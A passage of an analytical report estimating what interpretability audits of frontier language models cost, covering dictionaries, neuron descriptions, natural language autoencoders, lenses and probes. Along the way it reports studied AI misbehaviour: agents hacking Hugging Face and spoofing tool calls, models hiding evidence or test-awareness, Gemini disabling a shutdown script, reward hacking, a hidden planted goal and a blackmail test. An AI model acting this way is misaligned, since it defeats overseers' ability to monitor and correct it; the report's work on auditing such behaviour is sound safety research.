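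Turn-averaged dictionaries may need more text to train, because each turn provides only one example. If they need 1,200 examples per latent, the number in the smallest adequate buffers for Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary with 131,072 latents would need about 157 million turns. At 500 tokens per turn, running a model over that text would take about 0.3 per cent of the compute used to train it on 10 trillion tokens. That is feasible, but it's a guess whether averaged activations need the same number of examples per latent.

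Averaging also loses the order of events and dilutes anything brief. A 20-token sentence about hiding a mistake contributes 1 per cent of the average for a 2,000-token turn. Auditors could cut a long trace into shorter steps, but they would then have more steps to analyse. With 100 steps of 200 tokens each, the 60 million nodes in the earlier example would become 300,000, and the possible pairs would fall by a factor of 40,000. But the model never computes with these averages, so auditors can't calculate exact links between them as they can in an attribution graph.

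Auditors can also test the influence of a single sentence without reading any activations. They cut the trace off just before the sentence, have the model write a different one and continue from there, and check whether the outcome changes. A 20,000-token trace has perhaps 800 sentences. With ten new continuations for each, averaging half the length of the trace, the model writes 80 million tokens, or 4,000 times the length of the original trace. This takes about 0.0003 per cent of the compute used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, around 15,000 times less than the complete graph needs. At $5 per million tokens, it would cost $400.

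This kind of test can show that a sentence mattered, but not what computation produced it. It also misses any reasoning the model didn't write down, and ten continuations are too few to detect small effects.

### Tools built for short texts

The cost estimates so far depend on current tools working on long traces. Gao and colleagues trained all their SAEs, including the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, on contexts of 64 tokens. A 20,000-token trace is about 300 times longer. Their training data therefore included no activations that depended on something thousands of tokens earlier, such as a plan or an instruction that the model was still following. The dictionaries may work on long traces anyway, since many concepts probably don't depend on the length of the text. Turn-averaged latents, at least, stayed useful on turns 150 times longer than the average turn in training.

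Retraining on long traces wouldn't change the cost much, because the cost depends on the number of tokens, but the data would be less varied. Eight billion tokens make 125 million separate contexts of 64 tokens, but only 400,000 traces of 20,000 tokens. If a model tried to sabotage its task in one trace out of 10,000, the training data would include about 40 examples.

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long reasoning. They said near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, partly because models increasingly rely on sampled text, repeated interaction and tools. Almost a year later, Barez and colleagues warned of a widening gap as models develop reasoning "that we cannot yet trace".

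### What it costs just to read the text

Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning. Reading a short trace takes almost no effort, but reading the records of many agents working together can take a lot.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They covered roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million cache entries with the help of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). In a post of 14 October 2026, METR put the cost of the six days' model use at about $400,000 and estimated that two months would cost over $10 million.

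Those amounts are 0.4 per cent and over 10 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run, for investigating a single incident without reading any activations. If all of the $400,000 had gone on the transcripts, each would have cost about $300. Three people working six eight-hour days, at the $150 an hour used earlier, would cost about $22,000. The models therefore cost almost twenty times as much as the people's time on site, whereas human review was the largest cost in the earlier budget for short prompts.

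Such work is expensive partly because an agent rereads its accumulated text at every step. In *Cost Rollup* (May 2026), Konrad tallied the usage of a project in which a lead agent and 58 workers wrote 10.6 million tokens and reread 1.06 billion, 100 times as many. The project cost about $3,900 at list prices. Storing text for reuse and rereading it accounted for over three quarters of that, even though rereading costs only a tenth as much per token as reading new text. Agents that investigate other agents' transcripts incur the same kind of cost.

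An encoder has to process each token only once. Judging by the charges for new and stored text, Konrad's agents processed at most about 62 million new tokens. Rerunning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens on all of those tokens, and reading every site with dictionaries like Gemma 2 9B's, would take about 0.0015 per cent of the model's training compute. Around 650 projects of this size would bring the total to 1 per cent. Someone would still have to interpret the latents, and an agent that did so would incur its own charges for rereading text.

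Spending $400,000 didn't produce a reliable reading either. MINT Research reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident, and that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained successfully spoofed tool calls, so part of the record of the agents' actions was false.

### When the text becomes less informative

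Reading text is a good first stage only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and there are signs that the text is becoming less dependable. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026), METR warned that AI systems are starting to hide evidence of what they have done, and argued that developers should protect the tools that record AI behaviour because they are critical to security. A separate concern is that Claude Mythos 5.2 has improved at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and a model like that can leave things out without trying to hide anything.

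Models may also be able to learn to control how they write their reasoning. In *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (April 2026), METR trained four reasoning models on small sets of examples in which the reasoning followed instructions about how to write it. On tasks different from those in training, the models' average score for controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent. Their written reasoning was still hard for them to manipulate, although very little training had tripled the score.

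Even an honest trace would probably be incomplete. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) found that Claude can report on and reason with only a small set of its representations, and that a much larger amount of its processing is automatic.

An agent's activations can reveal things that its actions don't make explicit. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts a case in which latents related to strategic manipulation were active while an Anthropic model ran cleanup commands. In the same case, a separate reading of the model's activations described the commands as cleanup to avoid detection.

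Suppose a reader model a tenth of the size of the audited one checks the text of every trace and passes on the most suspicious 1 per cent, and the auditors then rerun the audited model on those and read every site. With Gemma 2 9B's dictionaries, this would take about 17 per cent of the compute used for inference, including 10 per cent for the reader. If auditors no longer trusted the text enough to filter by it, they would have to read every site on every trace, which would take 640 per cent, almost forty times as much.

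Auditors would more likely read one site on every trace. At about 5 per cent, this takes less computation than the small reader model did, but the result is harder to use. A text reader can give a verdict on a whole trace, while a dictionary at one site, with 50 latents active per token, returns a million activations for every 20,000 tokens. Unless auditors already know which latents matter, they need another model to interpret the activations, and that is likely to take more computation than the reading did.

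## Methods that need no learned dictionary

Most of the computation in a broad audit goes into training dictionaries, so a method that works without them could change the forecast of audit computation more than any faster kernel. The most radical proposal is to go back to analyzing the model's own neurons, an approach many researchers gave up on around 2023.

### Neurons as units

A neuron in most current models has three sets of weights, each d numbers long. Two of them read the incoming activation. The neuron passes one of the two results through a function that mostly shuts off negative values, then multiplies it by the other. The product is the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. The third set of weights is a fixed direction, which the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the residual stream. The neuron's positive and negative activations, its two "poles", may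 do different jobs.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) that researchers abandoned neurons because they misread the early evidence. In the best-known case, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

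Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible throughout. In the small ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If language models grow in the same way, a larger model will have more neurons to describe, but each will be no harder to describe. He reports similar results for language models with trillions of parameters.

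Tigges and colleagues followed in November with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the routed experts to zero, which raised the model's loss (its error in predicting text) by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

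AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model given a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The judge could also simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with simulated ones undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. The judge could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

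The 95 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron is active in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is equally accurate on active and inactive passages, only about 16 per cent of the passages it picked out of ordinary text would activate the neuron. The simulation is a harder test, and the text-writing test is harder still, since a vague description is unlikely to beat 10 billion tokens of real examples.

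A two-part study from Anthropic's fellowship programme reached similar conclusions by examining what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the model has to name either the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

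*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. It found that neurons detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours such as backdoors. Comparing the weights takes only a few operations per parameter, about as many as running the model on one or two tokens. However, this method can only find changes made after the original model existed, so it would miss a dangerous behaviour learned in pretraining, which both versions would share.

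### Describing 48 million neurons

With neurons, the cost of dictionary training disappears, and the cost of descriptions remains. Since each neuron has 3d weights,

number of neurons ≈ parameters in the MLPs / 3d.

For a trillion-parameter MoE model with activations of 7,000 numbers and nearly all its weights in the experts, this gives about 48 million neurons. A dense model of the same size with 128 layers would have about 9 million, because its activations would be wider and more of its weights would be in attention. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a catalogue of 8.6 million neurons across nine models.

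That number is manageable compared with the 300 million latents in the labelling example. At the 12.4 cents projected for a GPT-5.4 agent, 48 million descriptions would cost about $6 million, or 6 per cent of a $100 million training run. Describing both poles separately would double the cost. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, running it on 10 billion tokens to find passages that activate the neurons would add compute equal to about 0.03 per cent of that used in training.

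But agents that trace each neuron's circuit may need much more time than that price covers. If an agent spent 15 minutes on each neuron, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for their research agents, the descriptions would cost $48 million.

The table shows how the number of neurons grows, and how the cost of describing them grows relative to the cost of training. It assumes that each description costs the same at every model size.

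| How the developer enlarges the model | Neurons, 10× and 100× | Cost relative to training, 10× and 100× |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and width together, data grows with the model | 4.6× and 22× | 0.05× and 0.002× |
| Depth and width together, data fixed | 4.6× and 22× | 0.5× and 0.2× |
| More experts only, active parameters and data fixed | 10× and 100× | 10× and 100× |

The last row is the most expensive because routing lets a developer add parameters without adding training compute. The cost of an audit would rise from $6 million to $60 million and then $600 million while training compute stayed the same. However, a model has a definite number of neurons, so auditors know when they have described them all, which nobody can know about the features in a dictionary.

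### The dispute over neurons

The most detailed critique so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), is mainly concerned with scale. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

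Those two models differ a hundredfold in parameters, so the number of neurons needed per token grew roughly as N^0.66. If that continued, a model ten times larger than Gemma 3 27B would need about 1.3 million neurons per token, and one a hundred times larger would need almost 6 million. The number grew more slowly in the other families, rising sixfold in Qwen3 between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite between 2 and 8 billion.

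These counts matter most for tracing circuits. A complete attribution graph with 286,000 active neurons per token has about 46 times as many nodes as one built from Gemma 3 27B's denser transcoders. By the earlier formula, building the neuron graph for a 50-token prompt takes up to 0.0017 per cent of the model's training compute. At that upper limit, about 60,000 graphs would take as much compute as training the model.

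Auditors are unlikely to need complete graphs, though. The 286,000 neurons are needed to keep the model's predictions nearly intact on everything it reads. Explaining one answer may take far fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing circuits.

The same critique found that Goodfire's headline number leaves out the shared expert. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, but they also kept every neuron in the shared expert. With those included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent. This weakens the headline result but not the case for neurons in MoE models. If the model has 40 layers, like its predecessor, 12 per cent is about 22,000 neurons per token, fewer than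 the dense Qwen3 0.6B needs.

Another doubt is whether the experts themselves make their neurons selective. Neurons in experts look very selective when researchers test them only on the tokens the router sends to those experts. But in two MoE models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens without the router, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the text. Nobody has yet run that check on the model Goodfire studied, whose routing depends much less on the current token.

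The choice of text causes a deeper problem for audits. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is supposed to help anticipate behaviour in new situations, but Goodfire's results depend on the prompts it used. An average can also hide rare failures, which an auditor looking for a rare trigger would care about. If the whole 2.9 per cent rise in loss fell on one token in a thousand, the loss on those tokens would be about thirty times the average.

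Some critics reject the larger claim outright. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models.

Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. He argues that weak activations are mostly responses to related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Linsefors (2026) supports him with a theoretical argument in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, which holds that packing extra features into the neurons would create too much interference, while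 the residual stream has much more need for compression. If that is right, auditors can study MLPs through neurons but may still need a dictionary, or something like it, to read the residual stream. Even a complete catalogue of neurons would also leave out the attention heads.

The evidence that many neurons can be described now seems strong, but the descriptions have not been tested on the strange inputs that auditors worry about.

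### Translating activations into prose

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool used to trace Claude Opus 4.6's language switching to faulty training data, needs no learned dictionary. It consists of two networks. The verbaliser, a copy of the audited model, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer under study, tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

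Training starts with text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, from which the two networks learn roughly what a description looks like. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation, and trains the reconstructor at the same time. The finished NLAs reach 60 to 80 per cent.

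Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how long the reinforcement learning took for one model, Gemma 3 27B. It ran for a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised explained variance from 38 to 71 per cent. At the processing speed that Ameisen and colleagues assumed for the same chips, that is at most about 10²¹ operations, or 0.05 per cent of the compute Google used to train the model.

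A rough formula gives a similar answer. For each token of a description, the verbaliser takes about 2N operations to write it and 6N to learn from it, and a reconstructor with two thirds of the layers takes about 4N. The total is 12N. Dividing by 6ND gives

overhead ratio ≈ 2 × (descriptions × tokens per description) / D.

An independent developer trained an NLA for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in 800 steps with batches of 522, sampling eight descriptions at a time (ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*). If each batch held 522 activations and each description was 500 tokens long, the training took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, half the estimate for Gemma.

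N cancels in the ratio of the NLA's training compute to the model's. An NLA for a model ten or a hundred times larger takes ten or a hundred times as much compute, but the ratio stays the same if the model's training data is fixed, and falls to a tenth or a hundredth if that data grows in proportion to the model. In an MoE model, N counts active parameters for both the NLA and the model, so adding experts doesn't raise the ratio either. NLAs also seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, so a developer may not need a new one for every version.

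All this assumes that a larger model needs no more training steps. Explained variance grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less variance throughout than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions were informative. Anthropic gave each NLA a different training budget, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of model size.

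Memory is a more immediate problem. The pipeline has to hold two full-sized language models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. Each NLA also covers only one layer. Training 62 NLAs, one for each layer of Gemma 3 27B, would take about 3 per cent of the model's training compute.

### What NLAs found, and the price of reading with them

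In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer, so the team interpreted them as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy, not as evidence that it planned to mislead.

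The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested but didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the NLA describe them, and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. It flagged only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the team rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but not that its percentages are accurate.

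To test tools against a known answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the game in which a model hides its goal of exploiting scoring flaws. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs trained on generic text did not reliably help in any condition. But the NLA gave no benefit when agents could search the pretraining text alone, because simple searches quickly found the documents that had planted the goal.

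Success depended on which layer the NLA read. Text from an NLA just before the middle of the model named the scoring flaws, while text from an NLA two thirds of the way through did not, although it mentioned specific habits the flaws had caused. Auditors who could afford only one NLA might choose the wrong layer without realizing it.

The rate of false details in the descriptions stayed roughly flat with more training, so more training doesn't seem to fix them. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so auditors can check a claim by reading descriptions at more tokens, which takes more compute. Other limits don't depend on compute. The verbaliser may infer things the activation doesn't contain, and it may be unable to put some things into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor. It also describes a single point in the computation, so it cannot show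 how one step led to the next.

Reading is where NLAs become expensive. A description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing a token's activation costs about 500 times as much as running the model on that token. For X tokens,

overhead ratio ≈ 170 × X / D.

Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. In the earlier example of a model that wrote 375 million reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, describing every token would take about 60 times as much compute as all the model's training. Describing only 50 sampled tokens per trace would take about 16 per cent of the training compute. Model size cancels out here too, so these ratios would be the same for a model ten or a hundred times larger that wrote and trained on the same amount of text.

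In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged the model's awareness that it was being tested less often than the model's own text mentioned it. The text mentioned it in only one small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and a random sample of 50 tokens often missed that part.

An activation oracle is a related model that answers a specific question about an activation. Training it first to reproduce the text that came before an activation takes less compute than NLA training and often worked about as well. But small changes in wording moved scores by up to 10 per cent, and the oracle sometimes made up answers and stated them confidently. Auditors also have to know what to ask, and they probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether Opus 4.6 believed its user was secretly Russian.

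### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a much simpler way to get words out of an activation. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in its work on Claude's global workspace. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one activation would change if each number in another changed slightly. Researchers compute the Jacobians from an intermediate layer to the end of the model at many tokens, then average them into one d × d table per layer. Multiplying an activation by this table estimates what the activation makes the model more disposed to say, and auditors can read the result as a list of words.

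Computing an exact Jacobian takes one backward pass for each of the d numbers at the end of the model, and each pass covers all the earlier layers. With K tokens of sample text,

overhead ratio ≈ dK / (3D).

For d = 10,000, a sample of 100,000 tokens and a model trained on 10 trillion, computing lenses for all the layers takes about 0.003 per cent of the training compute. If the training data stays fixed, this share rises 2.2-fold for a model with ten times the parameters and 4.6-fold for one with a hundred times, because d grows. If the data grows in proportion to the parameters, the share falls to about a fifth of its original value at ten times the parameters and a twentieth at a hundred times.

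Applying the lens at every layer of a standard transformer adds only about a twelfth to the compute needed for inference, whatever the model's size. Scoring every token in a 200,000-token vocabulary at each layer adds about 1.7 times the compute of inference, though this ratio falls as activations widen. Auditors who are interested in only a few dozen words can skip most of this scoring.

Jacobians vary a lot from token to token, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey found in the October 2026 *Circuits Updates* that some are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and learns a weight for each, mostly to discard the bad clusters. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. It is still a single table per layer, so using it takes no more compute.

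A lens that outputs single words can't describe a plan, and it reveals little about computation that the model isn't disposed to put into words. Anthropic found that most of the computation is of this kind. The lens may be most useful alongside other methods. For example, Shone and Dunlap used J-lens readings to work out what neurons write.

### Probes

Probes take the least compute. Auditors collect examples with and without the thing they want to detect, run the model on them, save the activations and fit a simple classifier, usually a single direction. Running the model takes nearly all the compute, so a probe uses about X/(3D) of the training compute, where X is the number of tokens in the examples and D is the number in the training data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, ten thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each take about 0.00003 per cent. This fraction stays the same if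 the model grows without more training data, and falls to a tenth or a hundredth if the data grows tenfold or a hundredfold. A larger model needs new probes because its activations differ, but auditors can reuse the labelled text.

Adding more probes also takes little compute. Running 10,000 of them on one site of a model with 100 billion parameters adds about 0.1 per cent to the compute used for inference. This falls to about 0.02 per cent for a model ten times larger and to 0.005 per cent for one a hundred times larger.

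This makes probes practical for watching a model continuously, which is becoming more important. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Auditors can use probes to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect the signal in real time.

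Probes can't find a danger that nobody has thought of, and how well they work depends on their training examples. A probe trained on obvious lies may miss a subtle one, so a low score could mean either that the model isn't lying or that the probe missed the lie. Preparing 10,000 examples for each of 10,000 different dangers would mean 100 billion tokens of text, but running the model on all of it would take only about 0.3 per cent of the training compute. Most of the effort would go into deciding which dangers to look for and finding realistic examples of them.

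## The whole audit at ten and a hundred times today's size

To add up the cost of the whole audit, suppose that today's model is dense, with 100 billion parameters, 100 layers and three sites per layer, and that its developer spent $100 million training it on 10 trillion tokens. The two larger models have ten and a hundred times as many parameters, with depth and width growing together. Prices per operation, per token and per hour of work stay the same.

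The other assumptions vary a lot in quality.

| Item | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries for every layer | 15% of training compute today | Measured, on Gemma 2 9B |
| Text for each dictionary | Grows as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents | Measured on GPT-4, then extrapolated |
| Latents per site | Grow with activation width, or with parameters | Guessed |
| Labels | 300 million today, at 0.6 cents each with a detection test | Price derived, number guessed |
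| Transcoder for attribution graphs | 1.6% today, widening with the activations | Derived, growth guessed |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) for one layer | 0.05% today | Derived from a measured running time |
| Reading 10,000 reasoning traces at every site | 0.005% today | Derived |
| 10,000 investigations by agents, with an hour of human review each | $1.6 million at every size | Guessed |
| Mixture-of-experts (MoE) model | 12 total parameters per active one, latents grow with the total | Ratio published, growth guessed |
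| Account of nearly all features | A billion latents per site today, growing with parameters | Guessed |

Only the 15 per cent figure, from Google DeepMind (2024), covers a whole project. It includes about five sparsity settings for each dictionary, so auditors who knew the right setting in advance could start from a much lower figure, about 1.3 per cent for the widest full set.

### The total for each standard

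In the next table, "data grows" means the developer increases the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, and "data fixed" means the amount of text stays the same. Where an audit costs more than the training run, the table shows its cost as a multiple of the training run's cost.

| Audit | Today | 10×, data grows | 100×, data grows | 10×, data fixed | 100×, data fixed | Largest cost |
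|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted investigations | 3% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 3% | 4% | Transcoder (level with labour today) |
| Catalogue, latents grow with activation width | 18% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 26% | 41% | Dictionaries |
| Catalogue, latents grow with parameters | 18% | 32% | 65% | 3.2 times | 65 times | Dictionaries |
| The same catalogue for an MoE model | 9 times | 18 times | 37 times | 180 times | 3,700 times | Dictionaries |
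| Nearly all features, using dictionaries | 3,000 times | 7,000 times | 14,000 times | 70,000 times | 1.4 million times | Dictionaries |
| Every MLP neuron described, trillion-parameter MoE model | 50% | 2% | 0.1% | 22% | 10% | Descriptions |

At ten and a hundred times today's size, the dictionaries alone account for 2.5 and 0.4 per cent in the catalogue's second row when data grows, and for 31 and 65 per cent in the third. Labels and human review add little by comparison.

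If data stays fixed and latents grow with parameters, the catalogue passes parity at about four times today's size. If data grows too, it reaches parity at about 400 times. That assumes dictionary text grows as n^0.65. If the text has to grow in proportion to n, as it might for rare concepts, parity comes at about 17 times today's size even with growing data. With data fixed, starting from one sparsity setting moves parity from about four times today's size to about 26 times.

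The column for a hundredfold model with growing data describes a model that may never be built. It would need 1,000 trillion tokens and 10,000 times as much compute, which would cost $1 trillion at today's prices. Even 0.4 per cent of that is $4 billion. A developer would more likely increase the data more slowly than the parameter count. If data grew as the square root of the parameter count, a catalogue whose latents grow with parameters would cost about as much as training the model at ten times today's size, and over six times as much as training it at a hundred times.

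Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than the model assumed here, so applying its 15 per cent figure assumes that today's larger models need no larger a share. If the number of latents has to grow with the number of parameters, and Gemma Scope had about the right number, then a 100-billion-parameter model already belongs in the "10×" column. A model a hundred times larger than that would be about a thousand times the size of Gemma 2 9B, and its dictionaries would take about 134 per cent of the model's training compute, even if the training data also grew.

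The MoE row is best treated as an upper limit. It multiplies the dictionary costs by 58, assuming that the number of latents scales with total parameters and that each dictionary's training text grows with its width. Alibaba widened its MoE dictionaries only fourfold, and nobody has shown that they needed to be wider.

Some parts of the audit would cost more than the dictionaries. Labels from a GPT-5.4 agent would cost 37 per cent of today's training run, more than twice as much as the dictionaries, but in every larger case in the table the dictionaries would cost more than the labels. Testing each label's precision on random text would cost over five times as much as training today's model. For a model ten times larger, it would cost about 11 times as much as training that model, if data and latents grew with parameters and the latents became ten times rarer. If reinforcement learning took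 half the training compute, reading every practice trace at every site would take another 80 per cent of the training compute. That share would stay the same for larger models if dictionaries widened only with the activations. If latents grew with parameters, it would rise to about 370 per cent at ten times today's size and 1,700 per cent at a hundred times.

The totals leave out storage. Storing every activation for a model a hundred times larger than Gemma 2 9B would take over 6 exabytes (6,000 petabytes) if latents and text grew as in the catalogue's third row. But a team could avoid most of this by training all the dictionaries at the same time while the model runs. With data fixed at 10 trillion tokens, running the model would add only about 0.5 per cent.

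### Why the total could stay small

Auditors have settled some important questions without a catalogue. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic's usual alignment tests stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of them, but it had become better at noticing when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, a technique called steering, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple method, even though they take far more compute.

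Sometimes auditors don't need the activations. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They started with its written reasoning because they considered methods that read the model's internals too expensive. Gemini seemed confused because it couldn't both finish its mathematics problems and let itself be shut down. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

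But both investigations began with something people could see, a test score that had dropped to zero in one case and a model that had disabled a script in the other. Behaviour like this may become harder to spot. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports an experiment by the non-profit lab Transluce in which models answered more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employees. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do. The cost of an audit made only of targeted questions doesn't include the cost of looking for problems nobody thought to ask about.

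Reuse is a stronger reason to expect a low total, because developers update models far more often than they train them from scratch. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of one model, and a full set of dictionaries costs 15 per cent as much as the original training run. Ten full sets would cost one and a half times as much as that run. If each later version needed only a tenth as much dictionary training, the total would be about 29 per cent of the run's cost. The figure of a tenth is a guess, but most latents seem to carry over from an original model to its chat version, and NLAs also carry over well between fine-tuned versions.

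If an update adds a hidden behaviour, a dictionary trained on the old version may have no latent for it, and the averages that make reuse look safe would hardly change. Auditors could compare the two versions' weights directly, which takes almost no compute, and then retrain the dictionaries at the sites that changed most.

Sharing dictionaries could spread their cost further. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope partly because the cost of training a full suite of dictionaries was keeping ambitious work out of reach for researchers outside industry. Once one team has paid for the training, every other auditor of the same model can use the dictionaries for free. This is easy for open models, but a company with a closed model would have to give outsiders access to both the dictionaries and the activations they take as input.

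The neuron row in the table shows how much a cheaper method could save. If Cammarata is right that researchers can read the model's own neurons, the cost of explaining even every neuron falls from 50 per cent of the training cost today to 2 per cent at ten times the size, provided the training data grows too. If a developer enlarges the model only by adding experts, the cost rises to about five times the training cost. The row covers only the MLPs and allows an agent only 15 minutes per neuron. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the method works on their unpublished architectures, though it seems reasonable to expect that some of it will.

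Automation would mostly save time and have little effect on the ratio, because labour is already a small part of the total cost for larger models. Descriptions in prose should still let less specialised people do more of the reading. Tools such as SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

### Why it could reach parity

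The case for parity depends mainly on how many latents auditors need. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) suggests that the number of features a model stores in superposition may grow with its capacity, and that superposition may be more severe in larger models. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) left open whether the cost of dictionaries relative to the model grows faster or slower than the model does. Measurements published since then haven't settled this, because none shows how n must grow with N to keep the dictionary equally useful to an auditor.

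The best reply is that, with data fixed, the larger model would have to learn each feature from far fewer examples. This makes the highest figures in the table unlikely, including the 65-fold cost of cataloguing a model a hundred times larger. It is much weaker evidence against the figures of 32 and 65 per cent in the columns where data grows.

Reconstruction errors could also push the cost up. *Gemma Scope*'s dictionaries each cover one site, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, warns that even small errors may accumulate until the reconstructed activations drift from what the model does. Suppose the errors add up from layer to layer. A model with ten times the parameters has about 2.2 times as many layers, so each layer's error would have to be 2.2 times smaller to keep the total the same. With the exponent of 0.18 measured on GPT-4, that would take about 70 times as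 many latents per site. Even with growing data, the original 15 per cent would become nearly 800 per cent, and the part of the error that width can't remove would remain.

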